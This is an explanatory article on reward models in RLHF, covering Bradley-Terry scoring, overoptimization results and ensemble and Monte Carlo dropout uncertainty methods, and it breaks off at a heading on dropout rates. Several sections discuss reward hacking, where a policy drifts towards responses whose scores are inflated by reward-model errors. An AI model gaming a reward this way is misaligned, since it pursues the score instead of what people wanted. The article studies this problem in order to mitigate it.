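# Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout as uncertainty estimates for reward models, and why they often fail to beat the raw score

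## What a raw reward score is and what it would take to beat it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, an estimate of how good people (or an AI judge standing in for them) would find the response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores. Some of the scores are wrong, so the optimizer also shifts the language model towards answers whose scores are too high.

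Researchers have tried to flag untrustworthy scores with two techniques from research on uncertainty in neural networks. An ensemble is a set of separately trained reward models that score the same response. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout runs one reward model several times on the same response, switching off a random selection of its internal units each time. Both techniques treat a wide spread of scores as a warning. Ensembles have reduced the exploitation of reward errors in some training experiments. But *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) reported a ranking test in which averaged dropout scores did not beat the ordinary score from a single run.

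### From preference pairs to a number

Writing text fits the formal framework of reinforcement learning quite well, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), which is appended to that text. The framework also requires a reward, which writing doesn't supply. A program can check the answer to a sum, but not whether a letter of condolence is tactful.

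Developers fill the gap with comparisons. A rater sees one prompt with two responses and picks the better one. To turn many such picks into a score, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the usual form in a few steps. Each response has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as e raised to a score r, and dividing through by the strength of A, gives

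p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)).

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of 1 point means 73%, a lead of 2 points 88%, and a lead of 3 points 95%.

The network itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into a single number. For each pair in the training data, the loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

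The loss is about 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 points and about 2.13 when it trails by 2 points. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, which amounts to finding the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. The raw reward score is the output of one network trained this way, from one ordinary forward pass, with no averaging and no correction for uncertainty.

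Both formulas contain only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to each score changes neither the probability nor the loss. Since the two responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the network can add a different arbitrary constant to the scores for each prompt without changing the training loss. Only score differences between responses to the same prompt are therefore meaningful, and a score of 4 for a poem and 1 for an answer about tax does not mean that the poem is the better response.

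Even score differences between answers to the same question can mislead. Viswanathan and colleagues asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon 2019 and scored several answers with Skywork V1, a leading open reward model. Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion, received −1.3. Robert Farah, an equally correct answer because he won the men's doubles, received −19.3. That was slightly below the −18.8 for Jack Sock, who won no title there that year. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 18-point gap between the two correct answers implies that raters would almost certainly choose Djokovic.

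### How the score steers a language model

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt from a language model, scores them all with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the language model.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, which is called the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes responses with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. Two algorithms are common in the literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) compares each score with a learned prediction of the policy's score and limits how much each update can change the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average, which cancels the arbitrary constant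 in that prompt's scores.

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so small scoring errors produce a full-sized training signal whenever the group contains no larger differences. For example, if four equally good responses score 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 would give the same values.

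To keep the policy from drifting wherever the scores lead, developers usually add a KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of its starting model: it is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two. The policy then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model),

where a larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point. The penalty depends only on distance. It takes no account of whether a particular score deserves trust.

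### Overoptimization

The standard demonstration of overoptimization is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human labels are expensive, the study used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized against each proxy, with PPO and with best-of-n, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept climbing while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. This decline is called overoptimization, or reward hacking. Under best-of-n, the gold reward followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy (this β is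 unrelated to the KL penalty), so it peaked at d = α/(2β). Under PPO, it followed d(α − β log d). Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores. A KL penalty only had the effect of stopping early, with no measurable gain in gold reward at any given distance from the starting model, although the researchers warned that this finding could be sensitive to their settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used the same design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion to study how the attainable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. They found that it grows roughly as the square root of log M or of the KL budget, whichever is smaller. The policy's KL divergence from its starting model should therefore grow no faster than log M. Taken at face value, the rule implies that going from 30,000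 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about a tenth. Because labels are expensive, it is appealing to get more from the existing ones by identifying which scores to distrust.

### What an uncertainty estimate would have to add

Knowing that scores are noisy is not enough to improve on them. Gao and colleagues worked through the simplest case, in which the score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the noise averages zero, the expected quality of a response is

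average quality + (score − average quality) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

Where the noise has the same variance for every response, this expression rises steadily with the score. The response with the highest raw score is then also the best bet, and an uncertainty estimate cannot change the choice. (The gold reward in the experiment actually fell, so noise of this tame kind cannot have been the whole trouble.)

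The choice changes once the noise differs between responses. Suppose quality has mean 0 and variance 1. Response A scores 3.0 with a noise variance of 1, and response B scores 2.5 with a noise variance of 0.25. The expected quality of A is 1.5 and that of B is 2.0, so B is the better pick despite its lower score. To beat the raw score in this way, an uncertainty estimate has to vary among responses to the same prompt and be larger where the score is less reliable.

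An uncertainty estimate also has to measure the right kind of uncertainty. If a reward model is trained only on English customer-service chats, its scores for two answers about Icelandic inheritance law will be close to guesswork, because nobody rated anything similar. This uncertainty is epistemic, and more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variation in the labels. For example, raters might split 50 to 50 between a warm birthday greeting and a witty one, and a thousand more ratings would not change the split.

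A single reward model may output the same 50% in both cases. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, gives the standard way to tell them apart, which is to split the total variance of the predicted preference into two parts:

total variance = variance of the models' predictions + average variance of the label under each model.

If two reward models put the chance that raters prefer the first legal answer at 90% and 10%, their average is 50% and the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from disagreement between the models. For the greeting, both models put the chance at 50%, so the total variance is again 0.25, but none of it comes from disagreement. Under the usual Bradley-Terry assumptions, only the rater's choice is random and the underlying reward is fixed, so any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. Some researchers instead assume that the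 reward itself is random, and train the network to output a variance along with the score.

Ensembles and dropout are meant to help by estimating epistemic uncertainty. Optimization moves the policy towards responses less and less like the ones raters compared. If scores are inflated there because the data contain little information about such responses, then reward models that fit the data equally well should score them differently, and the inflated scores should come with high uncertainty. This is an empirical claim, and it fails for any inflated score to which the estimate assigns low uncertainty.

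### Four tests of "better than the raw score"

The easiest test to run on preference pairs is to count how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response that raters preferred. Benchmarks often make this harder by adding more wrong answers. In most of *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), a reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time.

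To predict the model's own errors, the spread of scores should be wide where the ranking is wrong and narrow where it is right. Spread here means the standard deviation of the scores that ensemble members or dropout passes give one response. An ensemble might predict its errors well even if it ranks pairs no better than a single network, or it might rank well overall but have a narrow spread on the pairs it gets wrong. *RewardUQ* therefore counts confident errors separately from errors in general.

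A third option is to use the corrected score to choose among samples, as in best-of-n, and grade the chosen samples with a gold reward or an answer key. The test that takes the most compute and is closest to actual use is to train a policy on the corrected score and measure the policy. Training produces responses that no fixed test set contains, so a flaw in the score that was harmless on the benchmark can decide the result.

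A win or a loss on one of these tests does not determine the result on the others. Malik and colleagues found that, across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with results on downstream tasks when each model picked the best of 16 responses. The relationship largely disappeared when they ran PPO with 17 reward models. Very weak reward models did produce weaker policies, but suitable ones with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the top-ranked reward models hardly helped, chiefly because their training had started from a different checkpoint (a saved version of a model) than the policy's. For example, a reward model built on Llama Instruct worked poorly for training a Tulu 3 policy, although both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a prerequisite for good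 training but "not sufficient".

Even how well a reward model ranks responses can be only weakly related to how well it chooses among samples. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on the preferences of individual users, compared how three benchmarks rank reward models with how the same models rank when used for best-of-n and PPO. On Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, the best of the three benchmarks reached 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. It scored above 0.9 on a measure that gives most weight to the top of the list, so how useful the benchmark is depends partly on whether one needs the whole order or only the top models.

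Direct evidence on uncertainty estimates often comes only from tests that need less compute. *RewardUQ* covers ranking and error prediction but deliberately leaves out policy training, on the grounds that PPO's many components would obscure the quality of the estimates. That is a fair reason, but a method that performs best on these tests has not yet been shown to train a better policy than the raw score does.

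## Building an ensemble of reward models

Building an ensemble and using it to estimate uncertainty takes five steps: choose a base model, decide what will differ between the members, train them, put their scores on a common scale, and compute the mean and standard deviation of the scores for each response. The main difficulties are making the members differ enough at an affordable cost and removing differences between their scores that have nothing to do with uncertainty.

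### Origins

Researchers used ensembles of reward predictors before they had reward models for chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by having people compare short segments of behavior. To choose which comparisons to ask for, they sampled many pairs of segments, had each member of an ensemble predict which segment a person would prefer, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They did not use this variation to lower the reward of any behavior. They called the method a "crude approximation" and found that it made performance worse on some tasks. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, later wrote that it reduced the need for labels on around three quarters of the tasks.

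*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) gives the general recipe for neural networks. The method is to train several networks independently, five by default, and average their predicted probabilities. The loss has to be a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when a network predicts the true probabilities. The Bradley-Terry loss of a reward model qualifies because it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the rater's choice.

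The networks in a deep ensemble differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried bagging, which trains each network on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement and as large as the original set. Each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and the results got worse. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), random seeds alone were also enough to produce a diverse set of reward functions for recorded behavior.

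Reward models for text inherit nearly all their weights from a pretrained language model, and only the small output layer is new. In a deep ensemble, every weight starts at a random value, so evidence that random seeds produce enough variety there may not apply to reward models.

### Choosing the base model

The base model is the language model to which developers attach the output layer, or head. *RewardUQ* compared ensembles built on generic Qwen 3 models with ensembles built on Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of Qwen 3 models already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. It tested them on preference pairs, using a score that rises with confident correct rankings and falls with confident errors. Ensembles of small heads on a fixed base scored much better with Skywork than with a generic base. With a generic base, they scored worse than methods that also adjusted the base. Most earlier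 studies started from generic models, so they may have understated how well small heads can perform, at least on this kind of test.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran into a similar problem in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that could follow instructions but had never predicted rewards, and training only small add-ons for each member worked poorly. So they first fine-tuned the whole base, with several heads attached, on one preference dataset, and then trained the separate members on a second. The drawback is that every member starts with whatever errors the shared base has learned.

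### What can differ between members

The most thorough way to make members different is to give each one its own pretraining run. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The random seed set both the starting weights and the sample of text that each model saw. They fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. They then compared ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. The members with separate pretraining disagreed more outside the training data and made better ensembles. Few developers can afford several pretraining runs, but the team released all 15 pretrained models for others to use.

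Members that start from the same pretrained model can still differ in their fine-tuning seed, which sets the starting weights of the new head and the order of the comparisons. Fine-tuning updates the entire network, so weights at every layer can end up different. Gleave and Irving built their ensembles this way but suspected that the members stayed too similar to give good uncertainty estimates.

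They also varied the data. For each member, a coin toss decided whether each comparison counted double or not at all, so each member learned from about half of the comparisons. Resampling can be added to any other design without extra memory or passes. However, each member sees less data, and resampling did not significantly improve error prediction in Gleave and Irving's tests.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes less memory than separate copies. It keeps the base model's large weight matrices fixed and adds to each the product of two thin matrices, called an adapter. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, an adapter of rank 16 has 65,536 weights, 1.6% as many as the full matrix. Each member gets its own adapters and its own head, so members can differ in how they process the text as well as in how they score the result.

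The option that takes the least compute is to share the entire base and give each member only its own head. A head can be a single linear layer or a small network. *RewardUQ* used 20 heads with two layers of 128 units each. Some developers freeze the base, and others train it together with all the heads, as Zhang and colleagues did in one of their designs. In both cases, every head receives the same internal state. If the base represents a fluent false answer and a fluent true one almost identically, a linear head can score them very differently only if it has extreme weights.

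Another weakness of linear heads on a frozen base is that their preference loss is convex, so it has no separate minima in which different heads could settle. Whatever their seeds, heads trained long enough on the same comparisons would agree wherever those comparisons determine the answer. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that resampling the data is a good source of variety in this situation, although it hurt their own networks.

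The designs compare as follows, where k is the number of members, M is the number of parameters in the base model, L is the number in a head, and A is the number in one member's adapters. The parameter counts come from Zhang and colleagues.

| What differs | What the members share | Parameters to store | Passes through the base per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | Architecture and preference data | k(M + L) | k |
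| Fine-tuning seed | Pretrained starting weights | k(M + L) | k |
| Resampled comparisons | Depends on the design it is added to | No change | No change |
| LoRA adapters and head | Fixed weights of the base | M + kL + kA | k |
| Head only | The entire base | M + kL | 1 |

For a base model of 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, five full copies take 70 gigabytes, while five adapters or heads need little more than the 14 gigabytes of a single copy. Reinforcement learning needs this memory on top of what the policy uses. Zhang and colleagues could use three full copies for best-of-n but could not load them during PPO. LoRA saves most of this memory but little computation when scoring, because each adapter changes the model's internal states, so every ensemble member needs its own forward pass.

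Training only separate linear heads also takes less time and disk space than fine-tuning every model in full. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, fine-tuned one reward model with 2 billion parameters in 51 hours on four GPUs, then trained ten linear heads on the frozen model in another 7 hours. At the same rate, ten full fine-tuning runs would have taken about 510 hours, and the models would have filled about 90 gigabytes of disk space instead of 9.

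### Training the members

Full copies and LoRA members can train one after another or in parallel, each with the ordinary preference loss. Heads on a shared base usually train together on the sum of their losses. If the base is frozen, this is the same as training each head alone, because no head's loss depends on another head's weights. If the base is trainable, all the heads influence the shared representation, so the members are no longer independent.

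*RewardUQ* adds two terms to the loss of each member:

loss = preference loss + (λ/d) × (squared distance of the weights from their starting values) + γ × average of (r(chosen) + r(rejected))²

Here d is the number of weights in the member, and λ and γ set the strength of the two terms. The λ term keeps the members diverse by pulling each weight toward its random starting value, which is different for each member. The preference loss can outweigh this pull where the comparisons determine a weight, but the weights they leave open stay near their starting values. The members then disagree most about responses that depend on those undetermined weights, as they should if their disagreement is to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The γ term deals with the scale of the scores.

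### Putting the scores on a common scale

For K members that give one response the scores r₁ to r_K, the mean and the standard deviation are

mean = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) / K

standard deviation = √( ((r₁ − mean)² + (r₂ − mean)² + … + (r_K − mean)²) / (K − 1) )

If the members' scores are not adjusted first, these formulas can give a very large spread even when the members agree on how the responses compare. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the preference loss, so each member can learn a different constant.

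Suppose member 1 gives two responses the scores 10.2 and 9.1, and member 2 gives them 0.3 and −0.9. Member 1 scores the first response 1.1 points higher than the second, and member 2 scores it 1.2 points higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these margins correspond to a 75% and a 77% chance that a rater would prefer the first response. The standard deviation of the two margins is only 0.07, but the standard deviation of the raw scores is about 7.0 for the first response and 7.1 for the second, which looks like severe uncertainty.

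The constant also makes some ways of combining the scores unusable. Taking the lowest score for each response would always select member 2 in this example, so the ensemble would behave like a single reward model. Similarly, if three members have widely separated constants, the median always comes from the middle one. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore call the minimum and the median "meaningless" for members with different constants. The plain mean still ranks responses to the same prompt sensibly, because the constants average to a single constant.

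Their remedy is the γ term in the formula above, which penalizes the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair. Member 1's scores sum to 19.3, so the squared sum is about 372. Subtracting 9.65 from each score gives 0.55 and −0.55, which sum to zero and keep the margin at 1.1. Centering member 2's scores in the same way gives 0.6 and −0.6. The standard deviation across members for each response falls from about 7 to 0.04.

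*RewardUQ* describes this centering as crucial and often overlooked, yet its hyperparameter search selected γ = 0 for some base models, always with a positive λ. Holding the heads close to small starting weights may limit the constants on its own. Centering also applies only to the training pairs, so a member can still drift by a constant on a prompt unlike any of them. The spread of margins on new prompts is therefore worth checking.

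A second remedy requires no retraining. For each prompt, the developer picks a reference response, such as one from the policy's starting model, and subtracts each member's score for it from that member's other scores. With the second response as the reference, the first response scores 1.1 and 1.2. This removes the constants on every prompt, including new ones, but each member has to score one more response per prompt. The resulting spread also includes the members' disagreement about the reference, so an odd reference response makes every other response to that prompt look uncertain. Subtracting each member's average score over a group of sampled responses instead reduces this problem.

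The third option is to measure disagreement about pairs from the start. Gleave and Irving computed the variance of the members' predicted probabilities that one summary beats another, and *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) likewise computes a variance for each pair of responses, using a five-member ensemble. This suits choosing which comparisons to label. It is less convenient as a training reward, which needs a number for each response. Probabilities also hide disagreement about large margins, because margins of 5 and 9 points correspond to nearly identical probabilities, 99.3% and 99.99%.

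Even on a common scale, the standard deviation from a small ensemble is a rough estimate. If the members were independent draws from a normal distribution, the typical error in the standard deviation would be about half its true value with three members, a third with five and a sixth with twenty. With three members, the number Zhang and colleagues used, two equally uncertain responses can get quite different standard deviations by chance. Adding more heads to the same base reduces this error but does not make the heads less alike.

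### How far identically trained models differ

Banerjee and colleagues measured the disagreement among ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings. The models, which they describe as independently trained, were linear heads on a single frozen Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. They scored responses from the four parts of RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, on a scale from 1 to 20. For each pair, they computed the variance across the ten heads of both the preferred response's score and the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. A constant that a head adds to both scores affects the first variance but not the second.

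The two measurements give a rough estimate of how much of the variance comes from such a constant. Suppose a head's deviation on each response is the sum of a part common to both responses and an independent part specific to that response, and that the specific parts have equal variance. The variance of the difference is then twice the variance of the specific part. The last column below shows the resulting estimate, calculated from the average variances.

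| Part of RewardBench | Variance of the score | Variance of the difference | Estimated share common to both responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 72% |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 92% |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 86% |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 99% |

By this estimate, between 72% and 99% of the variance in the scores cancels when one compares the two responses. The heads typically differ by about 2 points on a single response, but on Reasoning they differ by only about 0.3 points on the gap between the two responses' scores. Ranking the datasets by raw variance even gives the wrong order, since raw variance is lowest on Chat, where the heads disagree most about the gap.

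The common part may include more than a constant. If two responses are nearly identical, such as two versions of a program that differ by one bug, any misjudgment of their shared content also cancels when the two are compared. It would not cancel in a comparison with a completely different program. The estimates are therefore upper limits on the share that is safe to ignore, if their assumptions hold.

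The design of the heads helps explain why the common part is so large. The heads have no bias term, but the internal states for different responses share a sizable component, and a head's weights on that component act like a constant. The component cancels in the preference loss, so the comparisons don't determine those weights, and random differences between the heads can survive training. Training was also short, at 2,060 steps, or half a pass through the data. With this optimizer and a learning rate of 0.00001, each weight could move by roughly 0.02 at most, about the size of a typical random starting weight in a layer this wide. Some of the measured disagreement may therefore be left over from the start of training.

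Banerjee and colleagues emphasize that the variance of the differences is not zero, so the heads are not just shifted copies of one another. On Chat-Hard, the average variance of the difference is 0.80 but the median is 0.24, so a minority of pairs accounts for most of the disagreement.

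## Running Monte Carlo dropout on one reward model

Monte Carlo (MC) dropout needs only one trained reward model, so it takes far less memory than an ensemble of full copies. Dropout is a training technique that reduces overfitting by setting a random selection of the network's units to zero at each training step, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally switch dropout off when training ends. MC dropout keeps it on during scoring, so the same response gets a slightly different score on each pass.

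### The procedure

The developer chooses a number of passes T and a dropout rate d, the probability that a pass drops any given unit. On each pass, a random mask multiplies every affected unit by 0 with probability d and by 1/(1 − d) otherwise. The factor 1/(1 − d) keeps the unit's average value unchanged. The ensemble formulas then give the mean and spread of the T scores, with passes in place of members.

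Software libraries usually turn dropout off in evaluation mode, so the developer has to switch the dropout layers back on separately. Many current language models also have a dropout rate of zero in their configuration. With a rate of zero, all T scores are identical, and the zero spread only means that no dropout took place.

### The Bayesian argument

A Bayesian reward model would give every possible set of weights a probability based on how well it explains the preference data. These probabilities form the posterior distribution. If we scored the same response many times with weights drawn from the posterior, the spread of the scores would show the epistemic uncertainty, which is the uncertainty that remains because the data don't fully determine the weights. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network with billions of weights.

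Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that dropout training already approximates the posterior. Their argument uses variational inference, which adjusts a simpler distribution to minimize its KL divergence from the posterior. In the distribution they chose, the weights leading out of each unit are either all zero, with probability d, or equal to their learned values, so drawing weights from it is the same as drawing a dropout mask. They showed that ordinary training with dropout and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) minimizes an estimate of this divergence for a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model of unknown functions. The mean and variance over T passes then approximate the mean and variance under the posterior.

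The argument assumes that dropout comes before every layer of weights, that training and scoring use the same dropout rate, and that the weight decay matches the assumed prior and the amount of data. Even then, the best distribution of this simple form may match the posterior poorly. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Dropout*, found that the objective is not well defined, because the KL divergence between the dropout distribution and the posterior is infinite. Dropout allows only a finite number of weight settings, and the posterior, being continuous, gives any finite set of settings a probability of zero.

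The method can still work in practice. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and tested their predictions far beyond the data. The ordinary network's prediction was wrong, with no indication of uncertainty. The average over dropout passes was also wrong, but the standard deviation across passes was large. It kept growing with distance from the data in the network that used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, as its activation function (the non-linear function applied to each unit), but stayed bounded with tanh, which levels off.

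*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) justifies Monte Carlo dropout less formally. Dropping some parameters removes some of what the network learned, which resembles training on a different sample of the data. The resemblance is imperfect because dropout at scoring time does not retrain the remaining parameters.

### Dropout before a linear head

The simplest case has dropout only at the input to a linear head. The base turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers z, and the head multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

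raw score = w·z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Call each product wᵢzᵢ a contribution. With dropout, a random multiplier mᵢ scales each contribution. Its average is

(1 − d) × 1/(1 − d) + d × 0 = 1,

and its variance is

(1 − d) × 1/(1 − d)² − 1² = d/(1 − d).

The multipliers are independent, so the variances of the contributions add up:

expected dropout score = w·z

variance of the dropout score = d/(1 − d) × ((w₁z₁)² + (w₂z₂)² + … + (wₙzₙ)²)

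Suppose the contributions are 1, −0.5 and 2, and d is 0.02. The raw score is 2.5. The squares sum to 5.25, and d/(1 − d) is about 0.0204, so the variance is about 0.107 and the standard deviation about 0.33.

Averaging many dropout scores therefore gives the raw score. Averaging only a few adds sampling noise, which here has a standard deviation of 0.33/√T for T passes, or 0.16 for four. Dropout averaging can improve a ranking only by luck, whereas the members of an ensemble have learned different weights, so averaging their scores can cancel out individual errors.

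The variance formula uses the sizes of the contributions but not the number of relevant training examples. A score of 2.5 made up of 25 contributions of 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.07, while the same score made up of contributions of 5 and −2.5 has a standard deviation of 0.80. If unfamiliar text tends to produce large contributions that partly cancel, the response with the larger standard deviation may be less familiar to the reward model, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* suggests that dropout detects unfamiliar inputs because they rely on a broader set of parameters. In a linear head, however, spreading the same score evenly over more units reduces the standard deviation.

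The choice of masks also matters when comparing two responses. Suppose a second response has contributions of 1, −0.5 and 1.5, so it scores 0.5 points lower than the first. The standard deviation of the gap is 0.42 if each response gets its own random masks, but only 0.07 if both get the same mask on each pass, because the first two contributions then cancel. Sharing masks is closer to how an ensemble works, since each member scores both responses with the same weights. Standard software draws a new mask for every response in a batch, so the developer has to make the responses share one.

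With dropout deeper in the network, the average no longer has to equal the raw score. Suppose a ReLU unit receives inputs of 1 and −1, which sum to zero, so it normally outputs zero. At a dropout rate of 0.1, there is a 9% chance that only the negative input is dropped, and the unit then outputs 1.11. Its average output is therefore 0.1. Such shifts pass through later layers and can change the ranking of responses. They may also help. In Gal and Ghahramani's regression tests, averaging dropout passes gave lower errors than a single pass without dropout, although those networks had been trained with dropout.

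### Does the spread shrink with more data?

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as data accumulate. In a 2016 workshop paper, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Ian Osband objected that dropout does not behave this way. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) stated this objection as a lemma in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Dropout training minimizes an average loss over the data, and copying every example a thousand times leaves that average unchanged. The best weights and the dropout distribution therefore stay the same, although a thousand times as many independent observations should greatly reduce uncertainty. Osband and colleagues call the lemma "somewhat contrived", since real datasets do not grow by exact copying.

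A model with one weight shows the same problem without copying. Let the model predict w for every example, train it with squared error and dropout, and let the labels average y. The expected loss is

(y − w)² + w² × d/(1 − d) + a constant for the noise in the labels.

The best weight is w = y(1 − d), which gives the dropout predictions a standard deviation of y√(d(1 − d)). With y = 2 and d = 0.1, this is 0.6, whether y is the average of ten labels or ten million. If individual labels have a standard deviation of 1, the real uncertainty about their average is about 0.32 with ten labels and 0.0003 with ten million.

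One reply is that a deep network's spread can still change under a fixed dropout rate, because later layers can learn to dampen the noise. A more practical reply is to tune the rate. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, agree that the rate should fall towards zero as data grow, and describe a fixed rate as a "degeneracy". Their method replaces the on-off mask with a smooth approximation, so training can adjust the dropout rate along with the weights. One term in the loss pushes the rate towards 0.5, but it is divided by the number of examples, so it weakens as data accumulate. When they fitted a straight line with added noise, the learned rates started near 0.5 with 10 examples and fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic uncertainty fell too. The push towards 0.5 is stronger in larger networks, which could keep the rate high in a reward model with billions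 of weights and a modest number of comparisons.

Osband and colleagues accept that tuning improves the approximation but point out that it doesn't guarantee how close the result is to exact inference. *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* (2020) suggests a simpler way to tune dropout with Gaussian noise, by choosing the rate that best explains a held-out calibration set. For a linear head with fixed weights, however, changing the rate multiplies every response's spread by the same factor. This can correct the overall level of uncertainty, but it can't change which of two responses looks more uncertain, which is the comparison needed to choose between them.

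A Bayesian linear head does take the data into account. In the version that *RewardUQ* tested, the spread is

√(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = λI + the sum over training pairs of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the internal states for the preferred and rejected responses, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the prior. Every comparison adds to H, which reduces the spread for responses that depend on the same features. If there is one feature, λ = 1, and z⁺ − z⁻ = 1 in every pair, a response with z = 2 has a spread of 1 after 3 comparisons and 0.2 after 99.

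Another option is to sample the head's weights directly from their posterior. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, froze all but the last layer of a reward network for Atari games. They proposed random changes to that layer's weights and accepted or rejected each change according to how well the new weights fit the preferences. Because they had stored the frozen layers' outputs, they could draw 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop. For a linear head, then, dropout's speed is not a strong reason to prefer it to a method whose spread depends on the data.

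### Reward models trained without dropout

Most language models used as the base of a reward model are trained without dropout, and fine-tuning on preferences often leaves it off. A developer can still add dropout after training, but the Bayesian argument no longer applies.

Training with dropout changes the weights. For small amounts of noise, it adds approximately

½ × p(1 − p) × variance of the score margin

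to the loss on each preference pair, where p is the model's predicted probability that raters prefer the chosen response. This penalizes large contributions that make the margin sensitive to a few units. Without dropout, nothing in the preference loss discourages contributions of 50 and −48 where 1 and 1 would do. If dropout then removes one of those units, the score jumps, even if the comparisons determined it precisely.

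In Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide experiment, the weights adapted to the dropout rate during training. Tanh networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 started with different levels of uncertainty but ended with almost the same level. If a developer adds dropout to a linear head after training, the weights cannot adapt, and raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.2 makes every score's spread exactly 1.5 times as large. The spread then measures how sensitive the score is to randomly dropping units. This sensitivity may still correlate with the reward model's errors, but only testing can show whether it does.

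The obvious remedy is to train with dropout. For a large reward model, training only a new head on the existing base takes the least compute. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* describes a similar design for recorded behavior, with dropout on the last layer during both training and scoring, although ensembles worked better there. Dropout in the last layer, like an ensemble of heads on a frozen base, cannot measure uncertainty about the base's internal states.

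### Choosing the rate and the number of passes

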